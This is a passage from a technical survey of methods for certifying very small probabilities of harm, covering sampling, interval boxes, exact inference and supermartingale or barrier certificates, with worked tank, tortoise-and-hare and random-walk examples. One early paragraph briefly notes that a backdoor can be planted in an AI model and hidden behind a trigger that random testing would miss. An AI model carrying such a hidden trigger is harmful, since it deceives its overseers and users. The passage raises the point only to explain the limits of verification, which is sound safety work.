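Counting is much less useful if the bound must hold for every starting state. Suppose the tank starts two-thirds full one day in 100,000. The one-in-a-thousand risk on such a day adds only 10⁻⁸ to the average, so the system passes. The quadrotor bound is also an average over starting states. For the tank, engineers could simulate only the fullest start, but they would first have to prove that a fuller start is always worse.

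Counting works even less well when there is an adversary. Suppose a controller opens a floodgate when it receives one particular 40-bit message. A random message has about a 10⁻¹² chance of matching, so millions of random runs would almost certainly miss it, yet an attacker who knows the message succeeds every time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Other nondeterminism causes the same problem, because the simulator has to choose some behaviour and the count applies only to that choice. One yes-or-no choice per hour allows 16.8 million schedules in a day, even if the choices don't depend on what the system does.

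The remaining obstacle is cost. The next table shows how long one processor would need to complete enough harmless runs for 95 percent confidence.

| Threshold | Runs | 1 millisecond per run | 1 second per run | 1 hour per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 50 minutes | 35 days | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 35 days | 95 years | 340,000 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 95 years | 95,000 years | 340 million years |

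A thousand processors would divide these times by a thousand, and billions of runs are feasible for small systems. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran language models of up to four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The bottom row applies to a system that makes a million decisions and has a total risk budget of one in a million. Simulating the system's whole lifetime in each run doesn't reduce the computation. The threshold per run rises to one in a million, but each of the 3 million runs now contains a million decisions, for a total of 3 trillion.

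## Why does subdividing the possibilities break down in many dimensions?

A simulated run shows what happens for one set of random values. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so each calculation shows what can happen for a whole range of values, and finitely many calculations can cover every possible run. The most direct way to get a certified bound is to cut the space of random values into boxes, run the model once on each box, and add up the probabilities of the boxes where harm is possible.

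Suppose a second tank holds 1.5 cubic metres, starts empty and has no drain. Each hour's inflow is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 cubic metre, independently of other hours. Over two hours, the inflows are the coordinates of a point in a square, and the tank spills if they add up to more than 1.5. Dividing each side of the square into quarters gives 16 boxes:

- In one box, both inflows are between 0.75 and 1. The total is between 1.5 and 2, so a spill is certain.
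- In two boxes, one inflow is between 0.5 and 0.75 and the other between 0.75 and 1. The total is between 1.25 and 1.75, so the boxes are undecided.
- In the other 13 boxes, the total cannot exceed 1.5.

The probability of a spill is therefore between 1/16 and 3/16. (It is exactly 1/8.) Smaller boxes would narrow the range.

Beutner and colleagues' tool, GuBPI, automates this for programs with branches and recursion. It traces the program's possible paths, treating each random draw as an unknown between 0 and 1, and divides the range of each unknown into intervals, which combine to form boxes. The lower bound counts only the boxes whose results certainly lie in the set of interest, while the upper bound also counts those whose results might. If a path is still recursing at a chosen depth, GuBPI replaces the rest of it with a range that covers anything it could return. Beutner and colleagues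 proved that the bounds always enclose the true value and, for a broad class of programs, can be made as close to it as desired.

One condition for the bounds to get arbitrarily close to the true value is that no calculation uses the same random value twice. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Splitting the range into smaller boxes shrinks this error but never removes it. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives an example with two outcomes that score +10 and −10. The same unknown choice governs both, so they cancel and the expected score is exactly 0, but a calculation that treats them as separate choices gives a range from −5 to 5.

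Boxes work well when rough bounds are enough to answer the question. In *Quantifying Program Bias*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) used them to check whether a hiring program selected minority applicants at more than 0.9 times the rate of others. Their example had three random quantities: ethnicity, college rank and years of experience. The upper bound on the ratio soon fell below 0.9, which proved the program unfair by this standard. After they changed the program to give experience five times the weight, the lower bound rose above 0.9, which proved the new version fair by the same standard.

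### How many boxes does a tiny threshold need?

The error comes from the undecided boxes along the boundary of the harmful set. That boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so with d random values and boxes of side h, about h^−(d−1) boxes lie across it. Each has a volume of hᵈ, which leaves a total volume of about h undecided. (The exact figures depend on the size and shape of the harmful set. For the two-hour tank, the undecided volume is h/2.)

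For a threshold of one in a million, we might want an undecided volume of 10⁻⁷. This takes about 10⁷ boundary boxes in two dimensions, 10¹⁴ in three and 10²¹ in four. A computer that handled a billion boxes a second would need a hundredth of a second in two dimensions, 28 hours in three and 32,000 years in four. These times leave out boxes far from the boundary, which the computer can settle while they are still large. Plain counting, by contrast, needs the same number of runs in four dimensions as in two.

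Subdividing can isolate a rare harm in two dimensions, where a square with a millionth of the unit square's area has sides of only 0.001. But in d dimensions, a cube of volume v has sides of v^(1/d), so a cube with a millionth of the unit cube's volume has sides of 0.25 in 10 dimensions and 0.87 in 100. Suppose the harmful points fill this last cube, which sits in a corner of the unit cube. Cutting every axis in half gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, boxes. Each box contains some harmful points, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is still 1.

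A cube is easy to isolate if we know where to cut, since a single cut at 0.87 on each axis separates it exactly. Slanted and curved boundaries are harder. Suppose the second tank fills for 10 hours and holds 8.86 cubic metres, so it spills only if nearly every hour brings heavy inflow. The probability of a spill is about one in a million. With boxes of side 1/50, the upper bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, about twice the true value, and roughly 170 billion boxes are undecided. A statistical test that gives a similarly loose bound needs tens of millions of runs.

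GuBPI has a shortcut for rules like this one, in which harm depends on a weighted sum of the random values. It splits the range of the sum instead of the range of each value, and computes the volumes of the resulting flat-sided shapes. Beutner and colleagues found that this usually works better than splitting the range of every value. But the volumes are slow to compute in many dimensions, and many models don't reduce to weighted sums because they multiply random values or pass them through curved functions.

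Timings from Beutner and colleagues show how quickly the running time can rise with dimension. They tested GuBPI on a mixture model, in which data come from one of two bell curves. It took 39 seconds in one dimension and 4 hours in two, about 370 times as long. If a third dimension multiplied the time by the same factor, the calculation would take about two months. A statistical check of the same model, which repeats the inference on simulated data, took 1 hour in one dimension and 1.5 hours in two. Two timings are too few to establish a rate of growth, but Beutner and colleagues write that the method "scales exponentially with the dimension of the model".

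Faster software can't make up for this for long. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) reports that the method in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) was at most 15 times faster than GuBPI. On the mixture model, a speedup of that size would not offset the extra running time from adding one dimension.

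Dimension can also hurt methods that don't use boxes. Diabolo, the tool of Zaiser and colleagues, fits a steadily shrinking curve over the distribution of a program's results. They used it to bound the average value of a variable in a lopsided random walk:

| Dimensions of the walk | Certified range for the average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.999 to 2.542 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 | 7.394 to 100.4 | 80 seconds |
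| 3 | 9.443 to 685,000 | 290 seconds |

The range for three dimensions is correct but hardly useful.

### Too many paths

Programs whose only randomness is coin tosses have no continuous ranges to divide, but they can have too many paths. Every "if" whose outcome depends on chance can double the number of paths, so 100 in a row may give about 10³⁰. This is called path explosion. Beutner and colleagues report that GuBPI could not list the paths of some programs without loops in reasonable time.

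In *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013) choose a finite set of paths, bound the probability of the event on each, and add a "coverage" term, c, for everything they left out, so they don't have to list every path. This is the b + c rule that produced the table of jam patterns for the first tank.

The rule is useful when a few paths account for nearly all the probability and the threshold is not too small. For a tiny threshold τ, the unexplored probability c must be below τ, however safe the system is.

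The taller version of the first tank spills only after four jams in a row. Over a year, a run of four jams can start in 8,757 places, each with probability 10⁻¹², so the risk of a spill is at most 8.8 × 10⁻⁹, more than a hundred times below the threshold of one in a million. But a year has nearly nine jams on average, and the chance of more than 25 is still above one in a million. A path-by-path verifier would therefore have to check every pattern with up to 26 jams to get c below the threshold. There are about 10⁷⁶ of these patterns, and nearly all are harmless.

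Loops without a fixed end raise the same problem, since a verifier has to stop following them at some point. Zaiser and colleagues add the probability of the runs still going at that point, which they call the residual mass, to the upper bound. If each round of a loop has a one-in-three chance of leading to another, the residual mass falls below one in a million after 13 rounds. If the chance is 999 in 1,000, this takes about 13,800 rounds.

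The remainder must be even smaller when a world model is fitted to data. Zaiser and colleagues use a puzzle to show how conditioning on an observation affects a bound. Someone throws a die until a six comes up, and we learn that every throw was even. The probability that the first throw was the six is then 2/3. A verifier that follows only the first two throws leaves 1/9 of the probability unexplored, and its bounds on the answer are 1/2 and 5/4. The upper bound exceeds 1 because conditioning divides by the probability of the observation, which is only 1/4, and this magnifies the unexplored part.

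If the data had probability z under the model and the threshold is τ, the unexplored probability must be below about τz. Real data sets usually have a very small z, even under a good model. For z = 10⁻⁹ and a threshold of one in a million, the unexplored probability must be below about 10⁻¹⁵. Some models also weight each run by how well it fits the data, with no upper limit on the weight. Beutner and colleagues point out that the b + c approach may then give no finite bound, which is why GuBPI covers every path, at least coarsely.

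*Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers every possibility from the start. The method keeps the program's branching structure but ignores what its statements do, and calculates the highest probability of a violation that this structure allows. This gives an upper bound with no separate unexplored part. The bound may be very loose at first, and tightening it requires putting back some of the detail.

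### When 2,000 random variables are manageable

The number of paths is a poor guide to difficulty if many paths share the same future. Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020), in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, explain this with three coin tosses, x, y and z. Coin x lands heads with probability 0.1. The bias of y depends on x, and the bias of z depends on y. Listing the paths on which z lands heads gives four products of three numbers each. But once we know y, it no longer matters what x was, so we can group the terms:

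0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.471.

This saves little with three coins. But a chain of 1,000 coins has about 10³⁰¹ paths, while working along it one coin at a time takes only a few thousand multiplications.

Dice, a tool by Holtzen and colleagues, finds such savings automatically. It turns a program into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that branches on one random choice at a time. When two branches continue identically, Dice stores the shared part only once. It can then compute the probability in a single pass, in time proportional to the diagram's size.

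Dice can greatly reduce the computation required. Holtzen and colleagues tested it on Munin, a network developed to help interpret electrical recordings from muscles. Translated into a program, Munin has about 2 × 10¹⁶²² paths. Dice reduced it to a diagram with about 11,000 nodes and computed the exact probability distribution of one variable in 1.9 seconds. An exact tool based on symbolic algebra had not finished after two hours. Dice handles programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables, and its answers are exact, so they leave no gap between lower and upper bounds.

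How much the structure helps depends on the question. Dice took 67 minutes to compute the distribution of every variable in the Munin network, compared with 3.5 seconds for a solver that specialises in such networks. Dice also requires random choices to be discrete and loops to run a fixed number of times, and some programs have no compact diagram.

In the year-long tank example, only the number of jams in a row so far affects the future. A verifier can therefore keep five probabilities, for zero to three jams in a row and for "already spilled", and update them 8,760 times. This gives the exact risk in well under a second, whereas the path-by-path method would have to go through 10⁷⁶ patterns.

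The same idea works for the ten-hour tank with continuous inflows. Rounding each inflow up to the next fiftieth of a cubic metre can only increase the total, so the probability of a spill in the rounded model is a sound upper bound on the true probability. This bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, exactly what the boxes gave. We can compute it hour by hour, keeping only the distribution of the running total, which takes about 110,000 additions instead of 170 billion boxes. Rounding to thousandths of a cubic metre brings the bound within 4 percent of the true probability and takes about 45 million additions. At that precision, the box method would have about 8 × 10²² undecided boxes.

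Some continuous programs don't need rounding. *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a program that picks several random intervals and keeps drawing numbers from a bell curve to see whether every interval gets hit. The program only checks which intervals contain each number, so a finite set of possibilities can replace the continuous range without error. A standard model checker then computed the probability as 0.034474, even though the program has no fixed limit on its number of draws.

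Sankaranarayanan's survey chapter *Quantitative Analysis of Programs with Probabilities and Concentration of Measure Inequalities* describes a robot arm that makes 1,000 small movements, each with a random error in distance and angle. Harm means that the arm drifts too far in one direction, which happened in none of 100,000 simulated runs. The program draws about 2,000 independent random variables, and splitting each one's range in half would produce about 10⁶⁰² boxes. But the arm's position in that direction is again a running total, so a verifier needs to carry only one number from each movement to the next.

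The difficulty therefore depends on how much information a verifier must store between steps. A single running total takes little computation to track. But the simulated quadrotor from the rare-event tests has 12 state variables, and if all of them affect one another, dividing each into 50 intervals gives 2.4 × 10²⁰ cells, before counting any random gusts. A learned policy can make this worse, because a neural network's output may depend on every input at once and leave no small set of numbers that summarizes the past.

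## How can a certificate bound a tiny probability?

A certificate is a function on the system's states that passes a few checks, each covering at most one step of the system's behavior. With a certificate, there is no need to calculate how often the system ends up in each situation, as counting, subdividing and exact inference all do.

The idea comes from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only games that are fair or favour the house. The chance of ever holding £1 million is at most one in a million, no matter which games the gambler plays or how many. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching £1 million would end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible when no game favours the gambler.

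A certificate assigns this kind of fortune, V, to every state of the system. For a threshold τ, it has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/τ in every harmful state.
- From any state that is not harmful, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The proof that harm then has probability at most τ takes a few lines. Stop each run as soon as harm occurs, and write Vₙ for the value after n steps. By the fourth condition the average of Vₙ never rises, so it stays at or below 1. Runs that have caused harm contribute at least 1/τ each to this average, and the other runs contribute at least zero. Therefore

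1 ≥ E[Vₙ] ≥ (1/τ) × P(harm within n steps),

and the probability of harm within n steps is at most τ. Since n can be any number, the bound also holds for an unlimited horizon.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. The proof works for any number of dimensions and any shape of harmful set. If the model is nondeterministic, the fourth condition has to hold for every permitted choice, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

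Multiplying V by τ is often convenient because the new function, f, is at least 1 in harmful states and its starting value is the bound.

### The tortoise and the hare

*Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with a race to position 100 between a tortoise and a hare, in which the "harm" is the hare winning. The tortoise starts at 40 and the hare at 0. In each round the tortoise moves one step, while the hare either jumps two steps or rests, with equal probability.

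Let x be the tortoise's position and y the hare's. The certificate f(x, y) has three constraints:

1. f(x, y) ≥ 0 everywhere.
2. f(x, y) ≥ 1 if the hare has finished and the tortoise has not, which means y ≥ 100 and x ≤ 99.
3. f(x, y) ≥ ½ f(x + 1, y + 2) + ½ f(x + 1, y) while both are still running.

To find such a function, Wang and colleagues choose a template with a few unknown numbers and let an optimiser fill them in. Their template is an exponential,

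f(x, y) = e^(ax + by + c).

An exponential is always positive, so the first constraint holds automatically. Dividing both sides of the third by f(x, y) makes x and y disappear:

1 ≥ eᵃ(e²ᵇ + 1)/2.

One inequality now covers every position in the race. For the second constraint, a should be negative and b positive, since the hare's chances fall as the tortoise advances and rise as the hare advances. Among the hare's winning positions, f is then smallest at x = 99 and y = 100, so the constraint holds if 99a + 100b + c ≥ 0.

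The bound is the starting value, f(40, 0) = e^(40a + c). To make it as small as possible, we turn both inequalities into equalities and substitute. Writing s for e²ᵇ, this gives

f(40, 0) = ((1 + s)/2)⁵⁹ / s⁵⁰.

The minimum is at s = 50/9, which makes a about −1.187, b about 0.857 and c about 31.79. The hare therefore wins with probability at most 1.52 × 10⁻⁷.

With these numbers, every jump by the hare multiplies f by 1.695 and every rest multiplies it by 0.305. The average of the two is exactly 1, so f stays the same on average, as in a fair game. Anyone can check this without knowing how the optimiser works. Wang and colleagues print b as 4.26, which would make f grow about 760-fold per round on average. This must be a misprint, because 0.857 passes the check and reproduces their bound.

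The certified bound is about six times the true probability. The tortoise needs 60 steps to finish, so the hare has to make 50 jumps in the first 59 rounds to win. The probability of at least 50 successes in 59 fair coin flips is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. Some of the excess comes from races the hare narrowly loses. If it jumps 49 times and rests 10 times, for example, f ends at 0.18 instead of zero.

With this certificate, the race passes a threshold of 10⁻⁶ but would fail one of 10⁻⁷, even though the true probability is lower than both. Adjusting a, b and c could not help, because they already have the best values, so a tighter bound needs another kind of function. For affine programs, in which each step only scales variables and adds them together, Wang and colleagues proved that their algorithm comes as close as desired to the best exponential bound.

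They also give a faster algorithm that produces a looser bound. It looks for a quantity that falls by a fixed amount per step on average and whose changes all lie within a fixed range, then builds an exponential from it using Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality. For this race, the best bound of that kind is 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 25 times the true probability. An older method based on Azuma's inequality gives 8 × 10⁻⁴ at best. The race and the underlying argument are the same, but the older method's bound exceeds a threshold of one in a million by a factor of at least 800.

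### Chernoff bounds and heavy tails

The expression ((1 + s)/2)⁵⁹ / s⁵⁰ is the Chernoff bound for at least 50 successes in 59 flips. If S is the number of successes and s is above 1, then s^(S − 50) is at least 1 whenever S is at least 50, so the probability of at least 50 successes is at most the average of s^(S − 50). The exponential certificate does the same calculation one round at a time. It also works for programs with branches and loops, where the final outcome is not a simple sum of independent flips.

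This connection explains why exponential certificates suit tiny thresholds. In a race ten times as long, the hare needs at least 500 successes in 590 flips. The true probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰, and the certificate gives 7 × 10⁻⁶⁹. The event is more than 10⁶¹ times rarer than before, yet the certificate overstates its probability by a factor of only 18, up from 6. Because the error is multiplicative, a safer design, whose true probability is further below the threshold, is easier to certify.

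But the template requires e^(θX) to have a finite average for some positive θ, where X is the random disturbance in one step. Coin flips and bell curves meet this condition, but heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, does not. The faster algorithm requires steps of bounded size, which rules out even bell curves.

Suppose the strength X of a gust of wind exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1, and a gust above 100 causes harm. The probability of harm from one gust is then one in a million. The average of e^(θX) is infinite for every positive θ, because e^(θt) grows faster than 1/t³ shrinks, so no exponential in X can meet the third constraint.

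A certificate can instead use powers of X. For k below 3, the average of Xᵏ is 3/(3 − k), which gives an upper bound of 3/((3 − k) × 100ᵏ). The smallest bound, at k ≈ 2.8, is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 38 times the true probability. A designer who doesn't know how heavy the tail is has an even harder problem, because the tail determines which certificates are valid.

### Why take the logarithm?

In the race, algebra reduced the fourth condition to one inequality. This rarely works when a neural network chooses the actions. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a second neural network as the certificate. A learner trains the certificate to meet the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier looks for violations over the whole state space. If the verifier finds any, the learner trains the certificate on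 them and the verifier checks again. The paper's specification also requires the system to reach a goal, so the expected value of V must fall by at least a small fixed amount at every step until it does.

The difficulty for a tiny threshold is that V becomes very steep. Let D be the shortest distance between a starting state and a harmful state. Over that distance V has to climb from at most 1 to at least 1/τ. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in V per unit of distance, is therefore at least

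(1/τ − 1)/D.

For a threshold of one in a million and D = 1, this is 999,999.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent W = ln V instead. W is at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/τ) in harmful states, so its Lipschitz constant only has to be at least

ln(1/τ)/D,

which is about 14. For a threshold of 10⁻¹², the two figures are a trillion and 28.

Steepness matters because the verifier can't test infinitely many states. It divides the state space into cells, tests one point in each, and allows for how much the result could change elsewhere in the cell. A steeper function needs a larger allowance or smaller cells.

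Suppose the state moves by at most h within a cell, and this can change W at the next step by at most hK. The constant K combines the steepness of W, of the policy and of the system's dynamics. Since V = e^W, the expected next value of V can then grow by at most a factor of e^(hK) between the tested point and any other point in the cell. The logarithm has turned an additive allowance into a multiplicative one. It is enough to check at the tested point that

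ln E[e^(W at the next step)] < W_min − hK,

where W_min is a lower bound on W in the cell.

In an example from the same paper, the threshold is 10⁻⁴, W is at least 5 in some cell, K is 20 and h is 0.001. V is then at least e⁵, or 148.4, and the logarithmic check passes if the expected next value is below 145.5. The ordinary check must allow for V being as steep anywhere as it is near the harmful states, so it subtracts an allowance of 200. The expected next value would then have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is never negative. To loosen this requirement to 145.5, the ordinary check would need cells more than 60 times narrower in every direction, which means at least 3,600 times as many cells in two dimensions and 216,000 times as many in three.

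The condition concerns the average of e^W, so the logarithm does not make rare disasters look less important. Using the average of W alone would be unsound. Suppose a one-in-a-thousand event raises W by 10 and W otherwise stays the same. The average of W rises by only 0.01, but the average of e^W becomes 23 times as large, so the check correctly fails.

### The cost that remains

The number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Badings and colleagues acknowledge. They certified thresholds of one in a million, but only for systems with two or three state variables. The verifier also has to divide the range of the random noise into cells to bound the expected next value, which adds computation for every grid cell.

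Using a certificate is still far better than subdividing whole runs. If a system has three state variables and one random gust per step, a 1,000-step run involves 1,000 random numbers, so the possible runs would have to be divided into 1,000-dimensional boxes. The certificate needs only a grid over the three state variables and a separate one over the noise, however long the run.

The threshold also costs much less. Lowering it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes a million times as many harmless runs in a statistical test. For a logarithmic certificate, it doubles the minimum steepness. If the grid has to become finer in the same proportion, a three-dimensional system needs eight times as many cells. (The system must also be safe enough for a valid certificate to exist, of course.)

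Polynomial templates have a related problem, because covering the same starting states takes a higher degree as the threshold falls. Suppose f may be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the starting states and has to reach 1 at a distance of 1 from the centre, where the harmful region begins. If r is the distance from the centre, f = r² works only if every starting state lies within 0.0007 of the centre. If starting states can be up to 0.5 from the centre, the smallest even power of r that works is r²². More carefully chosen polynomials can have a lower degree. A general polynomial of degree 22 has 276 coefficients in two variables and about 550 million in 12.

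### What does a million steps require?

Systems like the tank, in which harm is certain sooner or later, can't meet the original four conditions for any threshold below 1. The usual remedy is to let the expected value rise a little. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, apply it to systems whose dynamics are a neural network plus bell-curve noise. They require a function B, called a stochastic barrier function, that is never negative, is at most η in starting states, and is at least 1 in harmful states. From every safe state, its expected next value may exceed its present value by at most β. The average of B after N steps is then at most η + βN, so the same argument as before gives

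P(harm within N steps) ≤ η + βN.

The tank shows how economical such a function can be. It needs only four numbers, which depend on how many jams in a row have just occurred:

| State of the tank | B | Expected B after the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| No jam in the last hour | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| One jam | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two jams in a row | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Spilled | 1 | |

In the second row, the next hour brings a second jam with probability 1/1000, which raises B to 10⁻³. Otherwise B returns to 0. The average is 10⁻⁶, the same as before. The expected value rises only in the first row, by 10⁻⁹. So η is 0, β is 10⁻⁹, and the bound for a day is 24 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Three short calculations cover 16.8 million patterns of jams and give a bound 9 percent above the true probability.

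The constant β is a risk allowance per step, but it can be much smaller than the risk in the worst state. After two jams in a row, the chance of a spill in the next hour is 1/1000. Multiplying this worst hourly risk by 24 would give a bound of 0.024. The barrier function gives a smaller bound because it also accounts for how rarely two jams occur in a row.

Over a million steps, a bound of one in a million requires β to be at most 10⁻¹², even if the starting term η is zero. If η is half the bound, β can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³. The ordinary tank misses the target because its β of 10⁻⁹ adds up to 0.001. The taller tank, which spills only after four jams in a row, has a similar barrier function with the values 0, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻³ and 1. Its β is exactly 10⁻¹², so it just meets the target for a million hours, or 114 years.

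This condition is very hard to meet for a neural network, because the verifier has to show that the expected rise in B is below 10⁻¹² in every safe state, including states next to the harmful region, where B is close to 1. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe region into cells and enclose the network between two linear functions in each one. Any gap between those functions has to fit within the allowance for β, unless the system lowers B enough to leave a margin. Systems that recover quickly from disturbances are therefore much easier to certify over long periods than systems that drift.

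The tank's barrier function, like the earlier proof, needs only an upper limit on the chance of a jam. In general, though, different values of an unknown quantity may need different certificates. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, treat each unknown quantity as an extra state variable that never changes, so one function of the state and the unknown quantities can cover a range of models. They find such functions automatically with polynomial templates, and have tested the method on random walks. Each extra variable adds a dimension to the search, so the search soon becomes difficult for models with many unknown quantities.

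### Certificates for finite models

If a model has finitely many states, a certificate can be a list with one number for each state. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such lists for Markov decision processes. In these models, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has known probabilities for the next state.

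Every number x(s) in the list lies between 0 and 1, and x(s) is 1 if s is harmful. For every other state and every available action, the checker computes the average of x over the possible next states. If this average never exceeds x(s), then x(s) is an upper bound on the probability of harm from s, whichever actions are taken. This is the supermartingale condition again, for a finite model. Chatterjee and colleagues derive it from a fixed-point theorem. The true harm probabilities are the smallest solution of a set of equations, and any list that passes the check is at least as large in every entry.

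For the tank, fewer than 100 numbers are enough to give an exact bound on the risk over a day: one for each combination of hours left and jams in a row, plus one for a spill.

Lower bounds can show that a system is unsafe, but proving them takes more than reversing the inequality. Suppose two harmless states lead only to each other. Setting x = ½ for both satisfies the reversed inequality, because each value equals the average over its next states, even though harm is impossible from either. Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such cases with a second list, which shows that harmful states are reachable.

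Every finite model of this kind has such a certificate, because its true probabilities always form one. A computed list can still be wrong in the last decimal places, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to the nearest available number. When Chatterjee and colleagues checked their results with exact fractions, they found that rounding had made many lists invalid. They got far more valid lists by always rounding in the safe direction and by moving each number only part of the way towards its new value in every sweep.

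Chatterjee and colleagues note that most tools stop when the lower and upper bounds are within a fixed distance of each other, typically 10⁻⁶, which is too coarse for a threshold of one in a million. In their experiments, they required a *relative* difference between the bounds of at most 10⁻⁶.

But the list has to fit in a computer. Their checker, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, handles about a million states, and producing the certificates usually took too long above 10 million states. A grid over the quadrotor's 12 state variables would be far too large.

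### Does a suitable certificate always exist?

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) state the supermartingale rule for the basic safety question in Markov chains, which are models without nondeterminism. The rule covers very general state spaces, including continuous ones. It is *complete* as well as sound, so if the harm probability is at most τ, there is a function that proves it.

Completeness helps little in practice, because the function its proof supplies is the harm probability itself, as a function of the state. In the race, this would be the hare's exact chance of winning from every pair of positions. That function meets all the constraints and gives a tight bound of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, but anyone who could write it down would already have the answer. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the function has a short formula, that a neural network of reasonable size can represent it, or that anyone can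 check it with little computation.

Most of the recent theory concerns more complicated specifications, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response, for as long as the system runs". Abate and Ichtchenko break these down into questions about safety and about eventually reaching certain regions. This gives complete certificates for models with countably many states, up to an arbitrarily small error ε. Because the error is additive, a tiny threshold requires a tiny ε. They leave open how to find the new certificates automatically and whether the results extend to models with nondeterminism.

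*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) compares the power of different certificates for proving that specifications of this kind hold with probability 1. The most powerful certificates in the hierarchy assign a probability distribution to each state instead of a number. One exists for every Markov chain that meets its specification, but such certificates are hard to construct automatically, so Kura and Unno built their tool around a weaker kind that is easier to search for. These certificates only establish that something happens with probability 1, so bounding a tiny probability also requires a safety certificate that provides the numerical bound.

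Wang and colleagues' completeness result is narrower but more practical. It covers only exponential functions and affine programs, but within those limits an algorithm finds a nearly optimal certificate. No algorithm can do this for all programs, because the general problem of bounding such probabilities is undecidable. When a search fails, the system may be unsafe, the template may be too simple, or the optimiser may have missed an existing certificate.

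## How small and how tight are the bounds that tools have certified?

Some certified bounds are far below any threshold a regulator would set. Wang and colleagues proved that a random walk with three variables violates its specification with probability at most 10⁻³²³⁰. Even a bound this small may not be tight, because the true probability may be smaller still. A valid bound also can't be lower than the true probability, so if that probability is 0.6134, even a perfectly tight bound is far above a threshold of one in a million.

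### Tiny bounds for short programs

Wang and colleagues tested their exponential certificates on programs with a few variables each. The bound of 10⁻³²³⁰ took 1.2 seconds to compute, and the best earlier method gave 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the same program. None of their exponential upper bounds took more than 1.72 seconds.

The experiments don't show how tight these bounds are, because no program has both an upper and a lower bound. But we can calculate the true probability for the simplest programs. One is the race between the tortoise and the hare, with different head starts for the tortoise. Another is a random walk that steps forward with probability 3/4 and back with probability 1/4, where "harm" means taking too many steps to get from 0 to 100.

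| Event | Certified bound | True probability | Bound divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 35 | 2.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 |
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 45 | 8.65 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 |
| Walk takes more than 400 steps | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 23 |
| Walk takes more than 500 steps | 1.57 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 35 |
| Walk takes more than 600 steps | 4.81 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 49 |

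Between the third row and the last, the true probability falls by a factor of about 10¹¹, while the overestimate only doubles. The overestimate also makes little practical difference. The walk's true risk drops below one in a million when the limit is about 360 steps, and the certificate can prove this once the limit is about 387, so the loose bound is enough for a designer who can allow the walk 8 percent more time.

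Small details in how a program is written down can matter more. Wang and colleagues' other algorithm, based on Hoeffding's lemma, could in principle prove a bound of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the race with a head start of 40. In the experiments it returned 9.08 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,400 times higher. The bound is weaker because their translation of the program splits each round into two steps, and the algorithm requires the same average decrease at both, although chance plays a part in only one. This roughly halves the exponent of the bound. The algorithm took 41 to 127 seconds per program, even though it is the one with a theoretical guarantee of reasonable running time.

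In a second set of experiments, on programs running on unreliable hardware, Wang and colleagues computed lower bounds on the probability that a program finishes correctly, which give upper bounds on the probability that it fails. For a random walk on hardware that fails with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, they certified success with probability at least 0.999984, so failure has probability at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is almost exact, because it equals the failure rate per step times 160, the average number of steps in a run, and when the rate is this small the total risk is very close to the sum of the risks at each step. For another program, Ref, at the same failure rate, the bound on failure was 0.0015. Two earlier methods had given bounds 3.3 and 4.7 times as high.

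### Narrow intervals that are not small

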